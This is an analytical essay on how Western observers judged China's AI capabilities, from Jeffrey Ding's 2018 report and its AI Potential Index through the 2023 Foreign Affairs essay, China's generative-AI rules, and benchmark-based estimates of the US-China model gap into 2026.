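# The "China AI hype" critique, from Deciphering China's AI Dream (2018) to The Illusion of China's AI Prowess (2023)

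## What did the 2018 report "Deciphering China's AI Dream" find, and how did it measure China's position?

The China AI hype critique is the argument that Western accounts overstate China's abilities in artificial intelligence (AI) and lead to bad policy. It began with *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), which Jeffrey Ding wrote as a graduate student at the University of Oxford. In 2023 Ding, Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao applied the argument to chatbots in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, and concluded that fear of China was a poor reason not to regulate AI in the United States. On the opposing side, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel set up by the US Congress, urged the country in 2021 to organize itself to win a technology contest with China. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational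 Awareness* that the United States had to reach superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, before China did. Here, "hawks" means people who see AI as a contest with China that the United States must win, and the term is not meant as criticism.

Much of the later argument concerns large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Analysts compare countries by how close their models come to the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time, and by their compute, the computing power for training or running models. An open-weight model has parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, that anyone can download and run. Ding wrote in 2018, before LLMs reached the public, when "AI" mostly meant facial recognition, speech recognition, self-driving cars and programs that played games. He therefore had to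 compare the two countries without a single product in which both competed.

### The 2017 plan and the talk of an arms race

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Two professors who advised the Chinese government called the match a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan. Ding translated its targets himself:

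- By 2020, an AI industry "in line" with those of the most advanced countries, and a core industry with gross output above RMB 150 billion (about $22.5 billion).
- By 2025, a "world-leading" level in some fields of AI, and core output above RMB 400 billion.
- By 2030, a position as the world's "primary" center of AI innovation, with core output above RMB 1 trillion (about $151 billion) and ten times as much again in related industries.

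The market research firm iiMedia expected the core industry to produce about RMB 15 billion in 2017. By that estimate, meeting the 2020 target required tenfold growth in three years.

Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, and Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google's parent company, who later chaired the 2021 commission, quickly called for a US strategy in response. Newspapers wrote of an AI arms race. A National Security Council memo about centralizing the 5G phone network cited China's success in the "algorithm battles" as a reason to act. In the Future of Life Institute interview *China's AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding* (2019), Ding gave this memo as an example of officials using Chinese AI to justify a largely unrelated policy. In a June 2023 interview, *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, he blamed part of the overestimation on a misreading of the plan,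 recalling that many Western observers took China's decision to make AI a priority as evidence that it already led.

The plan does not discuss arms races, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2019) noted, and in it the State Council promised to deepen international cooperation on AI rules. This offers little reassurance, because CNAS also found that most of China's leaders saw greater military use of AI as inevitable and were pursuing it aggressively. Kong and Li (2026), in *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"*, describe a newer "AI+ Initiative", first outlined in 2024, through which the government wants to embed AI in every sector of the economy.

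### Ding's four myths

Ding built the report around four beliefs he considered mistaken. One was that Chinese AI planning started with the State Council's 2017 plan. The city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month earlier, central agencies had issued a three-year AI plan in 2016, and in February 2017 the government had added AI to its list of national "megaprojects", a funding mechanism that dates from 2006. These earlier steps don't change the picture much. Ding accepts that the 2017 plan marked a definite national commitment, and Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, also date the top leadership's close attention to AI from that year.

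Ding found government agencies fighting over AI rather than a monolith run from the top down. The 2016 plan had given four agencies the job of advancing the industry, but the State Council then proposed an implementation office under only one of them, the Ministry of Science and Technology. By the time that office opened, fifteen offices were involved in the work. Ding saw a precedent in the drafting of the 2006 science plan, when the quarrel between bureaucrats and scientists grew so bitter that a group of prominent scientists attacked the draft in the journal *Nature*. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, the largest Chinese internet firms, also had their own interests, and they were already rich and did not need the state to build them up. Public investment had a mixed record. None of the 911 "government guidance funds", through which local governments and state firms invest alongside private capital,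 had yet sold a holding successfully.

In 2019 Ding told the Future of Life Institute that he had overemphasized central policy in the report and would have written more about localities and lesser-known firms. In a 2021 interview, McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, he said that local and provincial governments account for over half of China's public spending on science and technology. He gave the example of Hefei, an inland city that built a speech-recognition industry around one company, iFlytek, and one university.

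But a divided system is not necessarily weak. In the 2023 interview, Ding listed decentralization among the things that help a technology spread through an economy, because successful approaches can emerge from below. So his account of infighting and rival cities does not establish how far behind China was.

Ding also rejected the belief that nobody in China discussed the ethics and safety of AI. His main evidence was a November 2017 book by researchers at Tencent and a government-affiliated academy, who reviewed the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of safety and ethics commitments from a conference in California, and called for "strong regulations". But Ding also reported that only one of the more than 150 people at the Asilomar conference worked at a Chinese institution, as did only three of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed an open letter against autonomous weapons. His evidence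 showed that a discussion existed, but not that it influenced anyone with power. He acknowledged that there was no consensus and that some Chinese AI leaders dismissed the calls for regulation.

Ding also disputed the belief that China was winning an AI arms race. He argued that China might define "winning" differently from the United States, and that its capabilities were about half of America's. He later criticized the arms race metaphor itself, telling the Future of Life Institute that AI has no equivalent of the ironclads that Britain and France could count in each other's navies in the nineteenth century.

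### What translation contributed

Ding was born in Shanghai, grew up in Iowa and studied international relations at Oxford. He joined the Centre for the Governance of AI there as an intern, after it advertised for people who were interested in AI policy and preferably knew Chinese. He told the McKinsey Global Institute that while researching the report he came across the Tencent book, which was 500 pages long and little known to Western analysts, and began emailing translated chapters to colleagues. The emails became a weekly newsletter, *ChinAI*, which had more than 4,000 subscribers by the time of his 2019 testimony, according to the biography that the USCC printed. The newsletter entered its eighth year in 2026.

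The newsletter rests on Ding's view that most Chinese AI researchers can read English but most Western ones cannot read Chinese, according to a summary quoted in The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019). In *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI*, Ding (2019) wrote that Chinese outlets translate and analyze big Western developments within a day or two. He argued that because little information goes the other way, Western readers saw headlines about the spending of China's technology giants but not what their engineers were doing. He had translated an essay by Li Guofei, a writer well known among Chinese investors, who had interviewed Tencent insiders. Li reported that the company's customer data was scattered among departments that treated it as private property, that its algorithms still profiled users imprecisely, and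 that "pitifully few" engineers worked only on improving them.

This language gap may have helped produce the myth of the monolith, though Ding does not say so outright. The think tank New America had translated the State Council's plan into English in full, but much of the evidence of rivalry among ministries, cities and companies was in Chinese-language news, white papers and books. Someone who read only English would have encountered the central government's ambitions first and might never have learned of the rivalries. Some English reports also translated the measure used in the 2017 targets as "market size", but the Chinese term means gross output, which counts sales to other industries as well as to final users.

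One weakness of the method is that a single translator chose the texts. An essay on Tencent's failings is good evidence about Tencent in 2018 but weaker evidence about Chinese AI in general. A translator looking for confidence could have found that too, such as the passage in the Tencent book about China moving from "running after" other countries to "setting the pace". Ding needed numbers to get from examples to a comparison.

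### The AI Potential Index

The AI Potential Index (AIPI) is Ding's estimate of a country's share of the world's AI capability, on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 would mean that the country controlled the technology completely. He divided AI development into four drivers: hardware, data, research and the commercial sector. For each driver, he used measurable proxies, expressed as shares of the world total.

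| Driver | Proxy | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production, 2015 | 4% | 50% |
| Hardware | Financing of makers of FPGAs (reprogrammable chips), 2017 | 7.6% | 42.4% |
| Data | Mobile phone users, 2016 | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| Research | Number of AI experts | 13.1% | 26.2% |
| Research | Presentations at AAAI, a leading AI conference, 2015 | 20.5% | 48.4% |
| Commercial sector | Number of AI companies, 2017 | 23% | 42% |
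| Commercial sector | Investment in AI companies, 2012–2016 | 6.6% | 43.4% |
| Commercial sector | Equity funding of AI start-ups, 2017 | 48% | 38% |

Ding averaged the proxies within each driver and then averaged the four drivers, giving each the same weight:

China: (5.8 + 20 + 16.8 + 25.9) / 4 = 17

United States: (46.2 + 5.5 + 37.3 + 41.1) / 4 = 33

China trailed in everything except data. Some people thought that data alone would decide the matter. Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of Baidu, called it the "primary means of production" of AI and expected China's lead in it to outweigh the rest. Ding used the index to ask how much more data would have to count for that to be true. He multiplied the data score by a factor x, divided the three other scores by x, and set the two countries equal. China's other drivers add up to 48.5 and America's to 124.6, which gives:

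20x + 48.5/x = 5.5x + 124.6/x

Collecting terms gives 14.5x = 76.1/x, so x² is about 5.2 and x is about 2.29. Since data's weight is multiplied by x and every other driver's weight is divided by x, data has to weigh x² times as much as each other driver, or about 5.2 times. Ding wrote "over four times" because he reasoned only that both adjustments were larger than two. The exact figure helps his case, since data would have to make up nearly two thirds of the index before China drew level.

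This depends on the phone count being a fair measure of data, which it is not. Ding used it because he could find projections of China's share of the world's data (20% by 2020, 30% by 2030) but none for the United States. The American figure of 416.7 million "users" is larger than the American population, so it must count subscriptions. The phone count is also a poor measure of the data available for most uses of AI, because data is specific to its application, as Ding pointed out to the McKinsey Global Institute. Having the most phone users does not help a country develop self-driving cars. If China's share were 30% and America's stayed at 5.5%, data would need only about three times the weight of each other driver for China's score to match America's. But dropping the data driver takes the scores to 16 for China and 42 for the United States, so with Ding's equal weights, his worst proxy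 raises China's score relative to America's.

Hardware distorts the result more, and in the other direction. The United States leads by 61.6 points before the final division by four, and 40.4 of those points come from hardware. Without hardware, China scores 21 and the United States 28. Half of the hardware score is based on each country's share of chip production, which doesn't measure the chips its laboratories can use. Chinese factories met less than 13% of the country's demand for integrated circuits, and Chinese firms bought the rest abroad, including the graphics processors (GPUs) best suited to training AI. Production does matter if foreign suppliers may stop selling, and the US government had already barred Intel from selling China some high-end chips. Production share is therefore a better measure of China's exposure to a cutoff than of its computing power in 2018. The other half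 of the hardware score is based on the finances of four companies, two in each country, that make a kind of chip less central to training than GPUs.

The commercial driver combines older and newer data. China received 6.6% of investment in AI companies from 2012 to 2016, but 48% of AI start-up funding in 2017, more than the United States. Using only the 2017 funding figure changes the scores to about 23 for China and 32 for the United States. That figure may better reflect China's position at the time, or it may be an outlier, since China's share of start-up funding in 2016 was 11.3%. The older figure was also in doubt. Ding cites a rival estimate that gave China 33% of the world's AI funding and the United States 51%. Substituting it for the 2012–2016 figure gives China 19 and the United States 33.

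Any one of these changes leaves the United States ahead, with China scoring between two fifths and three quarters of the American total. Leaving out hardware and counting only the 2017 funding puts China ahead, 28 to 27, but also dropping the phone count puts it behind again. "About half" was a reasonable reading of the figures Ding had, but it depended a good deal on the choice of proxies.

Ding called the index a first cut, told readers to focus on relative sizes rather than exact numbers, and warned that he could use only measures with reliable data for both countries. The conference figures ended in 2015, although the field was changing fast. The index did not measure the quality of data or the presence of a few exceptional researchers. A year later, he told the Future of Life Institute that the phone proxy was "very raw".

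### The 2019 testimony

On June 7, 2019, Ding testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and is separate from the commission that reported in 2021. Helen Toner, his later co-author, sat on the same panel (agenda, Future of Humanity Institute 2019). The testimony used some of the AIPI's statistics but did not rely on its single score to make the comparison. That August, Ding told the Future of Life Institute that he now broke down national AI capability in three ways: by scientific inputs and outputs, such as research spending and publications; by layer of the industry, from basic software tools to applications; and by branch of AI, such as computer vision or language processing.

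This let him identify China's strength in facial recognition, where Chinese applicants had filed some 900 patents in 2017, against fewer than 150 in the United States. In self-driving cars, he thought the American firms Waymo and Cruise were far ahead. From 2003 to 2015, the United States also had more than seven times as many military patents mentioning "autonomous" or "unmanned" systems as China. He concluded, more firmly than the index had allowed, that China was not poised to overtake the United States in AI technology, because America kept structural advantages in research quality, the foundations of the industry and key branches of the field.

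Some of this evidence conflicts with Ding's own warnings. In a July 2019 interview for *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019), he objected to reports that ranked China first by its number of AI patents and papers, since researchers outside China cited American ones more often. The objection is sound, and it applies equally to counts of facial-recognition or military patents. The argument about the industry's foundations is stronger, because programmers in China, as elsewhere, were building on American open-source tools such as Google's TensorFlow.

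Ding also told Vanian that misinformation about China could push the United States into excessive or misguided policy. TechNode (2019) noted that the commission's annual report, published in November 2019, described China's chipmakers as largely inferior and its talent as short of America's, much as Ding had. But the commissioners still warned that Chinese advances in AI could undermine US economic leadership and give China an asymmetric advantage in war.

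## What did the 2023 essay say about Chinese language models, and how good was its evidence?

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese companies hurried to match it. In June 2023, Ding, Toner and Xiao argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Chinese LLMs trailed foreign ones by "years, not months". Chinese researchers had told them that the lag behind the best American models was at least two or three years. The essay also gave reasons to think China would not surge ahead: Chinese labs mostly reproduced and adjusted research from abroad, they trained their models on American chips, and censorship, regulation and a weak economy at home held them back.

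Xiao, a political scientist at Columbia University, had surveyed Chinese language models with Ding two months before the essay. Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board.

### The essay's four cases

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-sponsored nonprofit, announced WuDao 2.0 in the summer of 2021. It had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and *Forbes* called it "bigger, stronger, faster AI". But extra parameters help little unless the developer also adds data and computing power. The figure also covered more than one model. Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, list four that BAAI released under the WuDao 2.0 name: a language model, a model for text and images, an image generator, and another model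 from Alibaba and Tsinghua University.

The part of WuDao 2.0 to compare with GPT-3 is its language model, which came in versions with 11 billion and 198 billion parameters. The larger version was a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of its parameters on any given input, so comparing its parameter count with GPT-3's 175 billion overstates its size. The way BAAI's researchers worded their test questions may also have raised its scores. The Illusion of China's AI Prowess said that WuDao 2.0 combined the predictions of several models, which is not quite the same as being a family of separate models. BAAI published no paper that clearly describes the full system, so it is hard to tell which account is right. Either way, the press exaggerated one model, but that doesn't show how far behind BAAI was.

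Baidu presented Ernie Bot in March 2023 as China's answer to ChatGPT, but its chief executive, Robin Li, showed only recordings of it. According to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*, Li admitted on stage that it was "not perfect" and said Baidu was releasing it because the market demanded it. *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* said early users found that it was mediocre and made mistakes in basic math and translation. The essay cited no systematic test, though Ding said in his June interview that Ernie Bot fell short of ChatGPT on many language benchmarks.

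The essay's third case was a plagiarized literature review. In August 2021, more than 100 Stanford researchers published a long paper on "foundation models", the category that includes LLMs. Seven months later, BAAI published a 200-page review by almost as many authors, and within weeks a Google researcher found that it contained large sections copied from other papers. Chinese journalists suspected that senior scientists had passed the work to graduate students and given them as little as a week to write a section. This is good evidence of haste and poor supervision at one institute, but we can infer very little from it about the quality of Chinese models.

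Huawei's PanGu-α, from April 2021, is more relevant. Huawei trained it on its own Ascend chips and stopped after 40 billion tokens (the short pieces of text from which a model learns), or about one token for every five parameters. Ding and Xiao put its training compute at 796 petaFLOP/s-days, against 3,650 for GPT-3. (One petaFLOP/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations.) PanGu-α was larger than GPT-3 but received little more than a fifth of the training compute. Such shortfalls may have had causes other than Chinese-made chips, since Alibaba planned to train its PLUG model for 120 days on 128 Nvidia A100 chips but cut that to 35 days.

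### The survey of 26 models

Ding and Xiao studied 26 Chinese models released between 2020 and 2022, chosen mainly for their size and training compute. They read the developers' papers and announcements, interviewed researchers at leading labs, and followed discussions on the messaging service WeChat and the question-and-answer site Zhihu. The sample included image and video generators, as well as a language model with only 345 million parameters that its developers trained on a single chip in minutes.

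For the largest language models, they could compare training compute with GPT-3's:

| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters | Training compute (petaFLOP/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 3,650 |
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | April 2021 | 207 billion | 796 |
| PLUG | Alibaba | April 2021 | 27 billion | 427 |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | October 2021 | 245 billion | 4,095 |
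| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu and Peng Cheng Lab | December 2021 | 260 billion | 3,634 |

Yuan 1.0 used about 12% more training compute than GPT-3, which came out some 17 months earlier. ERNIE 3.0 Titan nearly equaled GPT-3's compute two months after Yuan 1.0, if the figure is right. Ding and Xiao also list a total for Titan that works out to about 490 petaFLOP/s-days, less than a seventh as much, and do not explain the difference. Yuan 1.0 is therefore the only well-supported case of a Chinese lab matching GPT-3's training compute. Equal compute doesn't guarantee an equally good model, but it is a firmer basis for comparison than parameter counts.

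The survey also supports the essay's claims about chips. The essay reports that 17 models were trained with Nvidia chips and three with Chinese ones, which matches the survey's entries. So the dependence on Nvidia was real, although Ding and Xiao could not identify the chip maker for the other six models, including Yuan 1.0, which used the most training compute.

Dependence on American chips would slow Chinese labs only if the supply stopped. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, but Singer and Sheehan judge that the effect was modest, because Chinese firms had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess" itself noted that Chinese researchers could still legally rent the best American chips from cloud companies.

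### "Not far behind" or years behind?

In April 2023 Ding and Xiao wrote that the performance of top Chinese models was "not far behind" the Western state of the art. In June they and Toner wrote that China trailed by years. They did not mention the earlier judgment.

Ding and Xiao had based the April judgment partly on parameter counts, which they treated as a rough proxy for performance because models tend to improve predictably with scale. They noted that Chinese developers had produced models larger than GPT-3 "within a year", which by their own dates is true of PanGu-α but not of Yuan 1.0. They also mentioned BaGuaLu, a mixture-of-experts model with 14.5 trillion parameters. But they acknowledged that the race to build larger models had slowed after DeepMind's Chinchilla showed that more data might matter as much as size, and they warned readers about the hype around WuDao.

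The rest of the April judgment came from benchmarks. The English version of Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 had set a record on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and the developers of two Chinese image generators reported better results than OpenAI's DALL-E. Developers had chosen and reported many of these comparisons themselves.

The newest American models partly explain the conflict. Ding and Xiao's sample ended in 2022, and they compared training compute only with GPT-3, which was almost three years old when their survey appeared. OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 by then, so the state of the art had moved well beyond their comparison. But Ding and Xiao published "not far behind" after those releases, so the timing cannot fully account for the change.

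Benchmarks also didn't measure everything that mattered to users. In his interview, Ding attributed the difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT largely to InstructGPT, OpenAI's work on using people's judgments of a model's answers to train it further. He had seen nothing like it in the 26 models, though he said he might have missed later work. He suspected that it required engineering know-how that papers don't convey. The best reason to prefer the June judgment to the April one is that a lab could match GPT-3's compute and do well on SuperGLUE without being close to a product like ChatGPT.

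The interviews may have supported the same conclusion, since people inside a lab know about failures that never reach a paper. But readers cannot check the interviews. "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess" does not report how many researchers gave interviews or which models they were comparing.

In April, PanGu-α's size was part of the case that China was close, but in June its lack of training was part of the case that China was behind. Differences in timing or method don't reconcile these two uses. The June reading is better because Ding and Xiao's own compute figures support it.

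The length of the lag is also uncertain. In the same month as the essay, Ding told an interviewer that Chinese labs had matched GPT-3 about one and a half to two years after its release, and he agreed that they were closer to one year behind than to five. His estimate barely overlaps with the essay's "at least two or three years". Both could be right if the gap had widened since GPT-3, but nobody could measure the lag behind GPT-4 until a Chinese model had caught up with it. The survey supported a lag of about a year and a half at the level of GPT-3. The only evidence for a longer lag was what the unnamed researchers had said and the poor reception of Ernie Bot.

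The evidence that Chinese labs mostly followed foreign research was better for 2023 than for the years after. Most of the prominent models in the survey were counterparts of American or British ones, and the absence of anything like InstructGPT is consistent with that claim. Kyle Chan later testified to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party that distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) did not fully explain Chinese progress, and that American researchers recognized genuine innovations in Chinese labs' published work.

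### China's rules for chatbots

China already had rules for chatbots when the essay appeared, and was drafting more. The "deep synthesis" provisions, which took effect on January 10, 2023, covered AI that generates text, images, sound or video. In the translation hosted by AGORA (2022), a database of AI laws, they require companies to verify users' identities, review both what users enter and what the system produces, and set up mechanisms for "dispelling rumors". The essay took this last duty to mean that a company was responsible if its AI contradicted the Communist Party line. The article on rumors is narrower, requiring a company that discovers someone using its service to spread false information to correct it, keep records and report it. But other articles ban a wide range of content and uses, including those that harm the nation's image, so the essay's reading of the rules as a whole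 was reasonable.

Regulators had written those provisions mainly with deepfakes in mind. After ChatGPT, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published a stricter draft on April 11. The translation by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) gives its text, and the Library of Congress (2023) and Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, describe what changed in the final measures, which took effect on August 15:

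| Subject | April draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and public services | Services to the public in mainland China |
| Training data | Companies must ensure that data is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Companies must take effective measures to improve data on these points |
| Security assessment | Required before any public service | Required for services able to sway public opinion or mobilize people |
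| Banned output | Filter it, and prevent a repeat within three months by retraining or similar means | Stop it, remove it and report it |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases | None in the measures themselves, though other laws still apply |

Toner had commented on the draft in *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a forum that Graham Webster edited for Stanford's DigiChina project in April 2023. She predicted that the data clause would most likely make it hard for Chinese groups to assemble the huge datasets they needed to keep pace. She also noted that the draft was supposed to cover research, but its other articles addressed only companies that provided products and services. She and her co-authors left this caveat out of the essay, where they wrote that the draft would apply to research and development.

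Ding, who co-wrote the essay, was less worried about the data clause. In his June interview he said that Chinese regulators often softened their drafts, as they had with data-storage rules under the cybersecurity law, and he expected them to drop the harshest terms of this one too. He thought the lasting burden would be the duty to keep chatbots from producing politically sensitive text. That same month, the essay presented the harshest terms as part of a possible "real impediment" to Chinese firms. It said that the rules were a draft, but not that a softer version was likely.

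Ding was right on both points. Baidu and other companies lobbied for changes, and Chinese scholars published objections. Bloomberg's *China Unveils Final Version of Generative AI Rules* (2023) described the government as acknowledging that it needed to compete. The final measures still required AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and made companies responsible for their systems' output. They were tougher than the draft in one way, because inspectors could now demand the training data and algorithms themselves, rather than only descriptions of them.

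### Whether the rules slowed Chinese developers

The data clause might not have set China back by years, even in its original form. *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a *New York Times* report that ran in The Star, estimates that it would have delayed companies by months in training new models. The final measures exempted models not offered to the public, so a lab could develop a model first and deal with censorship before releasing it.

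Release did take longer. Sun and Zeng cite a report that eleven companies had approval to offer generative AI to the public by September 4, 2023, about nine months after ChatGPT appeared. The Decoder, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the CAC also tested companies' models with political questions, and that companies had to remove problematic material from their training data and update lists of thousands of sensitive keywords every week. When the LLM developer Zhipu prepared to sell shares in Hong Kong, it warned investors that regulators might not always find it compliant.

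These drawbacks are real, but they are different from a loss of ability. "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess" had argued that because nobody understood the inner workings of LLMs well, the available controls worked more "like sledgehammers than scalpels", and companies would have to make their chatbots less useful to keep them safe. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models could not even count to ten, since eight and nine recall 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford, similarly predicted that censorship would keep Chinese models from approaching the level of ChatGPT, and a writer at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, warned that information control "may dramatically hinder" them.

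In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with leading American ones while subject to these rules. ChinaFile reports that researchers at the University of Southern California asked it more than 600 politically sensitive questions. R1 refused outright to answer fewer than 2% of them, but more than 11% of its answers did not match the question or the model's own reasoning, and some read like propaganda. Censorship had made R1 unreliable on politics but had not stopped it from doing well at mathematics or programming.

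The prediction that censorship would keep Chinese chatbots below ChatGPT's level was wrong. Censorship may still have made the models worse, but there is no uncensored version of R1 to compare it with. Yaqiu Wang, a fellow at the University of Chicago, told ChinaFile that political censorship shapes what a model learns, so false information can spread to other subjects.

Marianne Lu, a Stanford undergraduate, had already objected in *Risk of censorship to China's AI leadership ambitions is overblown* (South China Morning Post) that the rules mattered mainly for public chatbots, not for the industrial uses that would bring most of the economic gains. Employees of Chinese technology companies told her that the rules were not especially onerous. Their accounts are anecdotal, and Singer and Sheehan call the technical standards that followed the 2023 measures "still highly burdensome", though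 clearer than before. Lu also expected chips and a shortage of fundamental research to hold China back more than censorship would.

"The Illusion of China's AI Prowess" treated regulation and the weak economy as separate obstacles to Chinese AI. Singer and Sheehan argue that the weak economy helped to loosen regulation. China's growth fell to 3.1% in 2022, youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, and ChatGPT had shown the leadership that the country was behind, so officials gave up some control to help companies catch up. On their account, Beijing regulates hardest when it feels technologically strong, so its heavy-handed approach in early 2023 was a poor guide to what it would do once it felt weak. In December 2025, after DeepSeek and others had restored its confidence, the government proposed that companies train humanlike companion chatbots only on approved information, a requirement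 similar to one it had dropped in July 2023.

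## How far behind has China been since 2023?

"The Illusion of China's AI Prowess" overestimated China's lag, which it put at two or three years at least. OpenAI released GPT-4, the best model available when the essay appeared, on March 14, 2023. The first Chinese model to score about as well was DeepSeek-V2, released on May 7, 2024, just under 14 months after GPT-4 and 11 months after the essay. Estimates of the lag in 2026 mostly fall between two and ten months, depending on what people test and when they start counting.

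### From test scores to months

The GPT-4 comparison rests on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI, a research group, uses to put models on one scale. No single test can compare a 2023 model with a 2026 one, because a test hard enough for the newer model would defeat the older one completely. Epoch therefore combines many tests. It assigns each model an ability C and each test a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumes that

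expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch chooses the ability and difficulty values that best fit all the known scores, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they did take. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

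By Epoch's measure, Chinese models trailed US models by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. American developers built every model at the frontier during that period. Epoch calculates the lag for each day by taking the best Chinese score and finding how long ago the leading US model was last no better, counting scores within one point as equal.

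Applying the one-point rule to individual models in Epoch's data gives these matches. The last two rows use scores that Epoch revised in 2026.

| US model | Release | Chinese match | Release | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | November 2022 | Yi-34B | November 2023 | 11 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 (May update) | May 2025 | 5 |
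| o3 | April 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Qwen 3.6 Plus | March 2026 | 8 |

None of these lags reaches two years. The essay's estimate is easier to defend as a description of mid-2023 than as a forecast. "Three years behind" can mean that China's best model is only as good as an American model from three years ago, or that China will need three years to match America's best. GPT-3 came out in May 2020, so a Chinese lab with nothing better than GPT-3 in June 2023 was three years behind in the first sense. But that was true only briefly, if at all, since Yi-34B matched GPT-3.5 Turbo five months after the essay. Ding, Toner and Xiao were also arguing about how much time American regulators had, and the second sense matters more to that argument.

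The individual figures are less exact than they look. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 and no Chinese model had matched o3. In the 2026 data, DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 146.5, within a point of o3's 147.3. The margins of error are also wide. Epoch gives Kimi K2.5, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, a range of more than nine points, and eight points equaled about four months of progress in 2026. Some of that error probably affects all models alike, but a difference of a month or two between estimates still means little.

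### The gap in 2026

Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the leading American ones are closed, so many analysts compare open models with closed ones instead of comparing countries. Epoch found that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January 2026. Its earlier estimate by Epoch AI was three months. The substitution works well now but less well for 2024, when one of the strongest open-weight models was American. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind at its release, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

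Raschka used a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model had first scored as high to the release of the open model's weights. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on November 4. The lag had grown to 93 days by December 3 only because another 29 days had passed and Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model.

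Measuring on release day therefore gives China its shortest lag, and the average over all days is longer. The lag also depends on which date counts as the release. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that Moonshot had opened the model to paying users on October 23, before publishing its weights. Counting from that date would cut Raschka's lag from 64 days to 52. On another Artificial Analysis index, Moonshot's model scored 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368 on Raschka's scale, well ahead of the 337 for Moonshot's model.

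Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reached a similar figure from the length of tasks that models can complete, measured in the time a skilled person would need. It found that closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open ones could, and that this length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models. The lag is the time needed to grow by that ratio:

5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

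Mozilla estimated a shorter doubling time for open models, 3.9 months. If both rates had held, the open models would have caught up, but growth estimates based on so few models are unreliable.

### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of how far DeepSeek-V3 lagged at its release in December 2024 depend heavily on the measure. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an analysis of Artificial Analysis scores, matches it with Claude 3 Opus and puts it almost ten months behind. The research firm SemiAnalysis considers it a match for GPT-4o, which was then seven months old. In Epoch's 2025 data, it scored slightly above o1-preview, which was then about three months old, although Epoch gave the December version and a later update the same score.

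Developers can also prepare for public tests, deliberately or by training on web pages that contain the questions. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests, eight of them private, and found that open models were four to six months behind on the public tests but eight to ten months behind on the private ones. It also found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and then widened, whereas the Artificial Analysis scores suggest that it narrowed. Private tests are the better evidence, but with only about 110 data points they can't settle the trend. The estimated gap also depends on the matching rule. One reader commenting on the post calculated that DeepSeek V4-Pro could be five months behind one set of American models or eight to nine months behind another, depending on the threshold score.

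The gap between American and Chinese models is smallest in ratings by ordinary users, who see answers from two unnamed models and choose the one they prefer. On these ratings, Stanford's 2026 AI Index shows the best models from the two countries close to parity. But most people ask questions that both models can answer, so their votes partly reflect tone and layout. The ratings are therefore poor evidence of how well models do the hardest work, though they are a good guide to which chatbot people will like.

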